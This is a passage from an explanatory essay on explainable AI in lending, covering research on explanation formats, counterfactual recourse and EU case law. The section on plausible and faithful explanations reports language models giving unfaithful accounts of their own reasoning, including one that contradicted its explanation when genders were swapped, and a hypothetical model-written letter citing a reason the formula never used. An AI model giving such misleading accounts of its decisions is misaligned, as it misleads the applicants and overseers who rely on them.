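Sokol and Flach filled in a sheet for LIME. According to the sheet, LIME works with any predictive model, and its audience needs no knowledge of machine learning, although anyone reading an explanation of tabular data must understand what the inputs mean. Its explanations apply to one case only and come as fixed charts. They don't describe causes, can't adapt to the recipient, and don't show how much an input would have to change. They can also differ between runs because LIME relies on random samples.

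Most of these limits wouldn't show up with the lender's simple formula. With a more complex model, LIME would be unsuitable for two of the three recipients, judging by the sheet. The applicant wants a target, which LIME doesn't give. The regulator wants to know about all returning parents, and LIME's results for one person may not hold for the next. LIME suits the officer better, because the officer knows what the inputs mean and is looking at one file. But according to the sheet, LIME doesn't reflect how confident the model is, so the officer would need to get that information elsewhere.

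The lender could learn all this before building anything, but only if it already knew what each person was asking. A fact sheet describes a method and contains nothing about the lender's applicants. Its quality also depends on who fills it in, often the method's designer, and some items require judgement. Sokol and Flach add that a method may lose some of its theoretical strengths when implemented in software, so the lender should check whether a sheet describes the method in theory or the program it plans to use.

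### Numbers impress experts and laypeople alike

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, found that some people are impressed by an explanation they don't understand, though explainers may assume they will ignore it. The researchers asked participants to imagine being stranded on another planet, dependent on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. Participants watched videos of three robots that made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary English, one just announced its moves (for example, "I will move right"), and one displayed rows of unlabelled numbers.

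The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each available move was. They could show which move the robot rated highest, but not why, and participants didn't know which number belonged to which move. Ehsan and colleagues therefore expected the numbers to explain very little.

One group was 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course, and the other was 83 online workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education. Everyone ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. Participants also explained each ranking in writing.

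Overall, the robot that gave reasons did best and the one that showed numbers did worst. But the odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice as great for AI students as for people without an AI background. The AI students found it harder to understand than the robot that announced its moves, yet rated it more intelligent. The other group preferred the announcing robot to the numerical one on everything except intelligence, where they had no clear preference.

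The written reasons help to explain this. AI students took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following a proper algorithm, and many thought they could use the numbers to find faults, even when they did not know what they meant. Some people without an AI background were impressed because they could not understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". Knowledge of AI seems to have changed why people overrated the numbers, but not to have stopped them from doing it.

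These comments show that some people think this way, but not how common it is. The study also measured impressions of cartoon-like robots, not decisions with real consequences. An earlier version, *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), lists 53 people without an AI background instead of 83 but reports identical test results, so one of those figures is probably wrong.

Even so, a lender should be careful about showing attributions to people who can't interpret them. An applicant who sees "income: −2.00" may conclude that the decision was precise and scientific, although the figure is no evidence that the formula predicts repayment. The officer may make the same mistake by assuming that a screen full of figures would reveal any error.

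### Does tailoring to the person help?

Recent experiments only partly support adapting explanations to each person's expertise or way of thinking, though this seems a natural step if background affects how people read explanations.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, studied need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation: similar cases, a feature attribution, a rule or counterfactuals. After eight practice cases, everyone decided eight more.

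People who enjoyed effortful thinking weren't significantly more accurate than the others (p = 0.78) and didn't find the task significantly easier (p = 0.47). By a rough calculation from the published figures, their odds of a correct decision could be anywhere from 15% lower to 25% higher than the other group's, so the study rules out a large difference but not a modest one. Both groups said they relied most on the applicant's details, then on the explanation, and least on the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

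Cau and Spano review conflicting earlier results on need for cognition. In a 2019 experiment with music playlists, explanations raised the confidence of people low in this trait and lowered it among people high in it. A follow-up by the same team found no effect of the trait on how people perceived explanations. The team suspected that the results differed because the follow-up always showed the explanations on screen, whereas users in the first experiment had to open them. If a change of layout can remove the effect, a lender gains little by sorting applicants by thinking style.

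Expertise looks more promising. In *Is explanation the cure?*, a doctoral thesis on recommender systems, Wang (2026) compared people who received an explanation of a news recommender with people who received none. The explanation covered how the system worked in general and why it had chosen particular items. People with more knowledge of AI, better AI skills and more positive attitudes towards AI understood the system better after reading the explanation. People with less knowledge, weaker skills and less positive attitudes generally showed no comparable gain. They also understood the system less well to begin with, so giving everyone the same explanation could widen the gap.

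Confidence may also matter. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 online participants judge whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Some worked alone, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw a prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance overall, and they helped more when people were unsure of themselves or the AI was confident. Unlike a personality trait, a person's confidence can change from one case to the next, so an officer might benefit from an explanation of an unusual file but not of a routine one.

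None of these three experiments tested tailoring directly, which would mean giving some people an explanation chosen to suit them and others a standard one, then comparing how well they did. Wang's result shows that an explanation can fail people who know little about AI, but not that a simpler one would have worked. For now, a lender has better reason to adapt its explanations to the recipient's question and role than to their personality. It can find out the question and role by asking.

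### How explainers get the question wrong

A common mistake is to ask developers what recipients want. Developers are easier to reach, but they know too much, and the results for AI students in Ehsan and colleagues' study suggest that developers may also like numbers too much. The question bank has a similar problem because its questions from "users" came second-hand from designers, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. Even these second-hand questions exposed gaps in a list built from existing techniques. Of the 170 questions the designers recalled, 46 fell outside the list's categories. The researchers set aside 22 as too specific to particular products, but the rest included questions about how a system would change over time, what its terms meant, and how other people had fared with it.

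Asking recipients which explanation they like best can also mislead. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations. Yet there were some signs that counterfactuals made their decisions more accurate, although the result narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. People may also fail to ask for a kind of explanation they have never seen. The IBM designers recalled only three user questions about "what if" or how to get a different result, but few commercial products offered such explanations at the time.

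It is safer to ask people what they have to decide than which types of chart they prefer, since their preferences won't reveal what they need to know. A designer of supply-chain software told Liao, Gruen and Miller that users needed to know why a delivery would be late to decide what to do next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call might fix a small problem.

The last mistake is to give people everything in the hope that it includes what they need. A designer of medical software doubted that busy doctors would read about how an AI worked, but thought they would probably want brief confirmation of how it made decisions. Extra material can also do harm. In another of Wang's experiments, on film recommendations, a written explanation increased trust modestly, but the gain disappeared when illustrations were added. The lender could put the refused applicant's two routes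 to approval at the top of the letter and offer the formula, the data and the test results on request. If the applicant calls, the officer can find out what is still unclear and adapt the explanation.

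## Making the explanation intuitive without making it misleading

Once the lender knows what an applicant wants to find out, it has to give the answer in a form that feels natural to them. In the research Miller reviews, much of what makes an explanation feel right has little to do with whether it is true, so a lender that follows this research also has to check that its letters are accurate.

### Why this and not that

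When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Philosophers call the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil. In Miller's example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened a door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

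The refused applicant, who scored 9 with an income of £30,000 and 3 years in the job, might have either of these foils in mind:

- "Why did you refuse me when you approved my colleague?" The colleague has also been in the job for 3 years but earns £35,000, so the difference is income.
- "Why did you refuse me when you lent to me four years ago?" The applicant earned £30,000 then too, but had spent 6 years in their previous job and scored 12, so the difference is time in the job.

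Both answers are true, but each would be useless to someone asking the other question. The lender should name the comparison first and then mention only what differs. This is also less work, because answering a contrastive question doesn't require knowing every cause of the event, as the philosopher Peter Lipton argued. If the applicant hasn't mentioned a comparison, the lender can compare the refusal with an approval when writing a letter, or have an officer ask which comparison the applicant means when speaking by telephone.

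Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller also reviews, argue that some "why" questions have no foil, because people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. An auditor who wants to know how the lender reaches its decisions would learn too little from a single contrast.

### A few causes, but the right ones

People rarely expect a complete list of causes. In Miller's example, a story about a fatal car accident contains more than 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs, but people would mention only one or two of the causes when explaining the accident. They tend to choose causes that are unusual or that somebody intended. For example, the Challenger space shuttle's explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but the seals seem a better explanation because there is oxygen at every launch.

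A letter should therefore start with what sets this applicant apart and leave out what is true of everyone. But the most striking cause may not be the most important one. In Kahneman and Tversky's accident story, the victim had either taken an unusual route home or left work early, depending on the version. When asked how the accident could have been avoided, people tended to change the unusual detail, even though a teenager on drugs had driven the truck that hit him.

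Suppose a credit model takes 2 points off for low income and 0.1 for three recent changes of address. The applicant may find the address changes a more satisfying explanation, but the lender would almost certainly have made the same decision without them. The lender should choose which causes to include based first on their effect on the output, and only then on how striking they are.

People also focus on causes that someone could have controlled. In a study by Girotto and colleagues, a man arrives home too late to save his wife, delayed by abnormal traffic and by his own decision to stop for a drink. Participants overwhelmingly imagined him not stopping for the drink. The sentence "you changed jobs too recently" in a letter may therefore read as blame. A counterfactual such as "one more year in your job would have been enough" can avoid this.

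People also find simple explanations attractive. Read and Marcus-Newhall told people about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. People preferred a single explanation, pregnancy, to a combination of three separate ones. They may have sensibly guessed that a single cause was more probable, so Lombrozo ran similar experiments in which some participants learned how common each disease was. Many still chose the single cause when the combination was more likely, although the preference weakened, and it weakened further when Lombrozo stated the probability of the combination. If two separate problems led to a refusal, the letter should state both plainly, because readers may otherwise settle on one.

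Leaving things out can frustrate people, however. Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in soundness (whether the content was correct) and completeness (whether it covered all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete produced the best understanding but demanded more effort. People liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification more often when given them. Someone writing a short explanation can avoid some of this frustration by saying what it leaves out. The lender can truthfully write that income and time in the job are the only facts it scores. If it used 50 facts, it could name the two that mattered most and say how much the other 48 changed the score.

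### Causes before probabilities

Miller's third finding is that people are more satisfied by causes than by statistics. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam won't be content to hear that most students got about 50%. Explaining why most students did badly would help, and explaining what this student got wrong would help more. Similarly, "we refuse most applicants like you" doesn't tell an applicant why they were refused.

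The lender should therefore give the cause of the decision first and add a probability if the recipient needs one, as the loan officer does. To make such numbers easier to read, Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust*, suggest showing confidence scores alongside categories such as "best", "good" and "unsure" match. This is a design example for a calorie-estimating assistant, and they give no evidence that people understand it better.

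Causal language can also overstate what the formula shows. "We refused you because you have been in your job for only 3 years" may be true of the formula. But the formula doesn't support a claim about people in general, such as "People who change jobs are worse at managing money", even if short tenure is correlated with missed repayments. The letter should say what caused the score without suggesting what causes people to default.

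Miller notes that the explainer and the recipient may have different goals, and allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win trust or prompt a good action. This is a poor rule for a lender, because trust won with a false reason doesn't depend on whether the system is any good, so it isn't warranted. The practice also comes close to deliberate manipulation.

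### When a list of causes hides how they combine

A feature attribution fits people's preferences well because it can be short and each entry names one cause. But it can leave out how the causes work together, which may be what the recipient most needs to know.

Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, approach this problem mathematically. They start from axioms, which are properties that a good explanation should have, and work out which formula has them all. The formula gives a number to each feature and also to each group of features, to measure what the group does jointly. There are four axioms:

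- **Symmetry:** a group's number doesn't depend on what the features are called or the order in which they are listed.
- **Generalised 2-efficiency:** if someone merges two features into one, the merged feature gets the sum of their numbers. For example, one program may treat "isn't" as a single word and another may split it into "is" and "n't", but the total influence should be the same.
- **The limit condition:** the number for all the features together equals what they add jointly, beyond the contributions of every smaller group.
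- **Monotonicity:** if a group's joint effect is at least as large in one model as in another, whatever the other features are doing, and sometimes larger, its number is higher in the first model.

Patel and colleagues prove that only one formula, the Banzhaf interaction index, satisfies all four. It is simple when a model has just two features. Let v(1) be how much the output changes from a baseline when only feature 1 takes the applicant's value, v(2) the same for feature 2, and v(1,2) the change when both do. Then:

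attribution of feature 1 = ½ × v(1) + ½ × [v(1,2) − v(2)]

interaction of 1 and 2 = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2)

With two features, the attribution for each one averages what it adds alone and what it adds when the other is already present. The interaction is what the two features add together beyond the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose a lender gives applicants a risk score from 0 to 1 based on two yes/no features, low income and high debts. The baseline applicant has neither, written (0,0), and scores 0. The refused applicant has both, written (1,1). Model A outputs 1 only if both features are present, model B adds 0.5 for each feature, and model C outputs 1 if at least one is present.

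| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score with low income only | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Risk score with high debts only | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Risk score with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of each feature at (1,1) | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction at (1,1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In model A, each attribution is ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½, and the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. In model B, each attribution is ½ × ½ + ½ × (1 − ½) = ½, and the interaction is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. SHAP would give the same attributions, because with two features it takes the same average.

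An applicant who sees only "low income ½, high debts ½" would naturally conclude that paying off the debts would halve the risk score. That is true in model B, but in model A it would reduce the score to 0, and in model C the applicant could spend years paying off the debts without changing the score. The applicant can't tell from the list which model applies, because the two halves add up to the full score of 1 in all three.

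The interaction term shows the difference, but the lender shouldn't print it beside the attributions as if it were a third share. In model A the three numbers would add up to 2, because each attribution already includes half of the joint effect. A sentence works better, and for model A the lender could write, "Your income and your debts counted against you only because you have both."

Patel and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small decision tree that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For one 32-year-old, adding a capital gain of 6,021 left the predicted probability at 0.15 if the tree treated the person as unmarried, but raised it from 0.67 to 1.00 if it treated them as married. The interaction there is 1.00 − 0.67 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.33. (The last 0.15 is the prediction with neither feature, which was zero in the lender's example.)

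The axioms don't settle which formula a lender should use, because people may reasonably want other properties. SHAP's attributions always add up to the difference from the baseline, but SHAP fails the merging axiom. The Banzhaf index satisfies that axiom, but its attributions may not add up to that difference when there are three or more features. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs, too many to explain to a reader. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that mathematically justified explanations help people understand decisions. The lender could calculate the interactions among the few causes it plans to mention and describe the large ones in words.

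### Plausible and faithful explanations

A plausible explanation sounds right to the recipient, while a faithful explanation accurately describes what produced the output. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals. An explanation can have any of these qualities without the others.

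Faithfulness is also different from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model may give a wrong answer with a faithful account of the reasoning behind it. That account could help someone find the mistake. A convincing explanation that has little to do with what influenced the answer is more dangerous.

Suppose the lender asks a language model to turn scores into letters, and one letter gives recent credit card spending as the reason for refusal. Applicants would find this easy to believe, and it might be a sensible reason to refuse a loan. But the lender's formula uses only income and time in the job, so the letter is unfaithful. At best it offers what Miller calls a justification, which explains why the decision was good rather than how it was made.

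Researchers disagree about how faithfully language models explain their own answers. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* cites work by Madsen and colleagues that found low faithfulness across models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Every tested model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some explanations were still badly misleading. In a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, one model contradicted its own explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. A lender can therefore use a model's explanation of its own decision as a clue, but still needs to check it.

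Faithfulness to the model may not be enough either. In *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, Hancox-Li (2020) argues that robust explanations are desirable to the extent that we care about real patterns in the data or the world. An explanation is fragile, or not robust, if a tiny change in the input changes it a lot. Hancox-Li also argues that fragile explanations can be a moral hazard in some settings. For example, a lender that can get several different explanations of the same refusal may be tempted to send the least embarrassing one.

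However, *ExSum* (2022) points out that robustness can conflict with correctness. A model might consider debts for people earning under £35,000 and job tenure for everyone else. If it refused two almost identical applicants earning £34,900 and £35,100, the faithful explanation would be debts for the first and job tenure for the second. Making the explanations more alike would hide that the model treats similar people differently.

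The purpose of an explanation determines which standard matters most. An applicant who wants to be approved by this model needs to know what it does, even if what it does is arbitrary. A policy maker who wants to learn why people default needs to know the real patterns, which a faithful explanation of an arbitrary model won't reveal.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Language models usually support their answers with fluent explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how these explanations affect people. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9.

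In the main experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw responses from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time, but they weren't told how accurate it was. The responses varied in whether they included an explanation and whether they included links to sources.

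| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, so they also increased overreliance. Sources made participants more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding explanations to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

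Participants seemed unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. When there were no sources, they rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. People judging plausibility alone would be expected to give ratings like these.

Kim and colleagues chose unusually hard questions, ones that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, and wrong answers seemed more believable than right ones even without an explanation. The percentages would probably be better for everyday questions, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which a lender can't assume of links that a language model produces.

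Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One stated that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may account for part of the gap. Even so, a lender that polishes every awkward sentence in an explanation may remove clues that would have helped someone notice a mistake.

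### Putting the evidence beside the explanation

Sources can help only if people look at them, and 189 of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants never clicked on one. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by placing the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. They asked 208 online workers to assess eight claims each. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

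One group of 70 also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and another 69 saw an explanation of its verdict. The remaining 69 saw only the verdict and the certainty score, restated as a sentence. Everyone saw a mix of right and wrong verdicts with high and low certainty.

Almost everyone checked at least some of the evidence, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. They used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The type of explanation didn't significantly affect how often they used the verdict. These results are better than Kim and colleagues', but the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Warren and colleagues' participants could choose to do more research instead of committing to an answer.

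Explanations seemed to replace some of the participants' checking. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received explanations. Overreliance didn't measurably increase, perhaps because the explanations referred directly to the documents, which made errors easier to spot.

People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). Both correlations are small, accounting for about 7% and 8% of the variation in use. They also don't show whether trust affected checking or checking affected trust. Trusting people may have felt less need to check, or checking may have exposed errors and lowered trust. One participant's account fits the first explanation: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

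Warren and colleagues found that trust correlated positively with following the AI across all participants (0.425), yet they report negative correlations within all three groups. The negative figures may describe the use of evidence instead, but they don't state this. Sun's thesis reprints the same study, so it doesn't independently confirm the results.

The study also can't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had access to it. People were also imperfect judges of the evidence. Some treated documents with statistics as more credible, although they couldn't see where the documents came from. A lender could mislead people as effectively with selected evidence as with a selected explanation.

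### Checking that the explanation is still accurate

The lender can run most of the following checks before anyone receives an explanation.

1. Change the cause that the explanation names and run the system again. If a letter tells an applicant that £5,000 more income would be enough, the system should approve the same application with £5,000 more.
2. If the explanation names two causes, change each one separately and then both together. This would reveal the difference between models A, B and C without any formula.
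3. Explain a nearly identical case. If the explanation changes a lot, find out whether the model really treats the two cases differently or whether the explanation method is unstable.
4. Compare the short version with the full one. If someone who read everything would give the applicant different advice, the short version leaves out too much.
5. Produce explanations for decisions that are known to be wrong, such as loans approved because someone typed in the wrong income. If staff find them as convincing as explanations of sound decisions, the explanations won't help them catch mistakes.
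6. When a language model writes the text, compare every reason and number in it with the scoring record. If they disagree, correct the content instead of just smoothing the prose.
7. Show the recipient the facts behind the decision. If the refusal letter includes the recorded income of £30,000, an applicant who really earns £35,000 can see that the lender scored them on the wrong figure and should have approved the loan.

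## Leaving the recipient free to judge, contest and act

An accurate letter can still leave its reader worse off. The lender could truthfully tell the refused applicant that another £5,000 of income would have been enough. If the applicant treats this as advice, they may do something that lowers their score.

Explanations should therefore also be tested on whether they leave the recipient better able to decide for themselves, an ability philosophers call autonomy. A refused applicant has to judge how far to trust the decision, contest it if it was wrong, and work out what to do next. Information that helps with one of these tasks may be useless for the others.

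*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) applies this test to counterfactual explanations and to the lists of "principal reasons" that US law requires lenders to send to people they refuse. Both kinds of explanation pick out a few facts and leave out the rest.

### How a pay rise can lower the score

The applicant earns £30,000 and has been in the same job for 3 years. After reading that another £5,000 would be enough, they move to a job that pays £35,000 and apply again. Their time in the job is now 0, so they score 2 × 3.5 + 0 = 7, which leaves them three points short instead of one.

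| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a £5,000 rise from the same employer | £35,000 | 3 | 10 | Approved |
| Moves to a job paying £35,000 | £35,000 | 0 | 7 | Refused |
| Waits six months and gets a £2,500 rise | £32,500 | 3.5 | 10 | Approved |
| Waits a year on the same pay | £30,000 | 4 | 10 | Approved |
| Moves to a job paying £50,000 | £50,000 | 0 | 10 | Approved |

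The applicant would now need three years in the new job to qualify, but would have needed one if they had stayed in the old job. A new job would have to pay £45,000 for them to qualify as soon as they would have by staying.

The lender's statement was true, but it assumed that everything else would stay the same. People raise their income by doing things like changing jobs or waiting for a rise, which also change their time in the job. Barocas and colleagues give nearly the same example, and add that an applicant may not know that time in the job counts and so have no reason to protect it.

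The quickest fix is to add a sentence: "This assumes that you stay with your current employer, because changing jobs resets your time in the job to zero." A more thorough fix is to calculate the results of actions instead of isolated changes. Wachter and colleagues similarly proposed calculating a change in income together with a change of career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic situation.

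Researchers use the term "algorithmic recourse" for the means of reversing an unfavourable decision. Some of their methods screen out impossible advice, such as telling someone to become younger. That wouldn't have helped here, because earning another £5,000 is possible. The lender also has to know what else each action would change, which is easy with two facts but would be hard with 50.

The lender should also avoid writing "you need to earn £35,000", because another year in the job would also be enough. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods for generating counterfactuals produce a type of sufficient reason, so "would be enough" is the safer wording.

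### What else a target takes for granted

A program that looks for the smallest change has to compare pounds with years. Most researchers follow Wachter and colleagues in dividing each change by the median absolute deviation, which is roughly how far a typical applicant is from the middle one. Suppose that deviation is £10,000 for income and 4 years for time in the job. The extra £5,000 then counts as 0.5 and the extra year as 0.25, so the program recommends waiting. If the lender's applicants had more similar job histories, with a deviation of 1 year, the extra year would count as 1 and the program would tell the same applicant to earn more instead.

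Barocas and colleagues would rather measure a change by how much money, effort or time it takes, which differs a lot between people. Working hard for six months to get a rise makes little sense if waiting six months would also be enough to get the loan, but someone who needs the loan now and has a well-paid job offer can't wait. Advice can also conflict with a person's other needs. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance would be unwise to stay just to get a loan.

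In some models, a change also helps an applicant only up to a point. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more. An applicant told only to stay in their job longer might stay for five years and lose the advantage.

The applicant also needs to know which loan they would get. Suppose the lender charges 12% interest to people who score 10 and 6% to people who score 13. The extra £5,000 of income would only get them the 12% loan. To get the 6% loan, they would need £50,000 in their current job, or 7 years there on £30,000. Someone who would never borrow at 12% has learned nothing useful from the letter, and may not realise that a cheaper loan exists.

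Finally, the lender may change its model while the applicant is working towards the target. Lenders routinely retrain their models, for example after a recession. Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has since changed. This could force a lender to make loans that it now knows to be risky. A promise with an end date would limit that risk and still let the applicant plan.

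### Reasons that help someone object

Even a perfect target may not reveal what counted against the applicant. Suppose the lender also took 4 points off anyone who lived in certain postcodes. A resident with an income of £50,000 and 3 years in the job would score 10 + 3 − 4 = 9. The lender could truthfully tell them that another £5,000 would have been enough, without mentioning that they would have scored 13 if they had lived elsewhere. If most people in those postcodes belong to one ethnic group, the explanation has left out the applicant's best ground for a challenge.

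Barocas and colleagues warn that because counterfactuals favour whatever is easiest to change, they can hide the fact that a decision depended largely on something like race, and leave people believing that they controlled the outcome.

As Barocas and colleagues described US credit law in 2019, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific reasons that counted against them, in practice no more than four, and may not leave out a principal one. But the reasons can be very vague. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. A US lender should check the current rules before relying on this account.

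The official guidance that Barocas and colleagues quote also lets lenders choose the comparison group. It suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average, but the average can be that of all applicants or only of those who just passed. Both choices follow the guidance, yet switching between them can change the stated reason from income to time in the job, as a change of comparison group can with feature attributions.

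Principal reasons and counterfactuals are both meant to respect autonomy. Principal reasons are based on the idea that people deserve to know what weighed against them, while counterfactuals are based on the idea that people need to know how to get a different result. An applicant can use both, so the lender should list everything that counted heavily before it suggests any changes.

### The lender's power to choose

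With a complex model, the lender can't usefully tell an applicant everything, so it has to decide what to leave out. It also decides which changes count as easy and which interest rate to aim for. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender could use these choices to increase its profit, for example by explaining only how to get the 12% loan. Even a well-meaning lender ends up deciding what is best for the applicant, which they call paternalism in the name of autonomy.

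The lender could choose better if it knew more about the applicant. Whether to recommend a new job may depend on whether the applicant is ill, has a new baby or is saving to go back to university. The lender might find some of this on social media, but prying into applicants' lives damages the autonomy the lender is trying to respect. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. They draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. People who know lenders read their posts might, for example, hide friendships to protect their credit.

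Giving up private information doesn't always reduce autonomy. Clients tell their lawyers a great deal and are usually better off for it, but lawyers have a duty to act in their clients' interests, and lenders generally have no such duty. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar legal duty for organisations that explain their decisions.

The lender can avoid much of the paradox more simply by describing several routes and letting the applicant choose, since the applicant already knows about the baby. It could also provide a calculator for trying out changes, as the US company Credit Karma does for credit scores.

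But the more routes the lender describes, the more of its model it reveals. This formula is so simple that anyone who knows it is a weighted sum can work out from two routes whether any other applicant would pass. More complex models take more effort to reconstruct, but Barocas and colleagues still expect companies to resist giving people much freedom to explore.

They want companies to at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also recommend finding out what refused applicants do next and which of those actions succeed. The lender could follow up with everyone with a score of 9 whom it refused, and tell new applicants how many later qualified, how they did it and how long it took.

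### What the EU Court of Justice requires

BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer groups, argues that people can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions if they don't know why an algorithm made them. The Court of Justice of the European Union based a legal standard on much the same idea in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

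Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain its logic, and the company replied that the logic was a trade secret. CK won in a final court decision in October 2019. The city authorities in Vienna then refused to enforce the decision, although the company had given her nothing more. The Vienna court that heard her next challenge asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to.

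The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data to reach a particular result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company must explain this even if its model is complicated.

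The Court's main argument was that the GDPR also lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they can't fully use that right without understanding the reasons for the decision. The word "actually" matters because an objection to a plausible but invented reason wouldn't address the real one. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the score that CK received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

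An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving CK the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers. But the Court of Justice held that merely handing over a complex formula, or describing every step in detail, would not be concise or intelligible enough. It suggested that the Vienna court could instead accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

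This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, but a single counterfactual may not meet the standard. In the postcode example, a letter that mentioned only income would leave out one of the facts the lender had used. The Court's suggestion also doesn't solve the job-change problem, because a statement of how different data would have changed a past decision helps someone contest it but may still be bad advice about what to do next.

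The formula in the loan example is short enough that the lender could probably satisfy the Court by putting it into ordinary words. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling binds national courts across the EU that face a similar issue. A lender that operates only in the UK can still use the ruling as a standard for its letters.

A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. If it thinks the explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

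This protects applicants less than it may seem to. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, points out that consumers still have no direct right to learn how much weight each fact carries. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, asks whether authorities have the technical expertise to judge such disputes, and what companies must provide when even a model's developers don't fully understand it. The process can also take years. CK was still in court over a €10 phone contract more than five years after she won.

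### The AI Act's right to explanation

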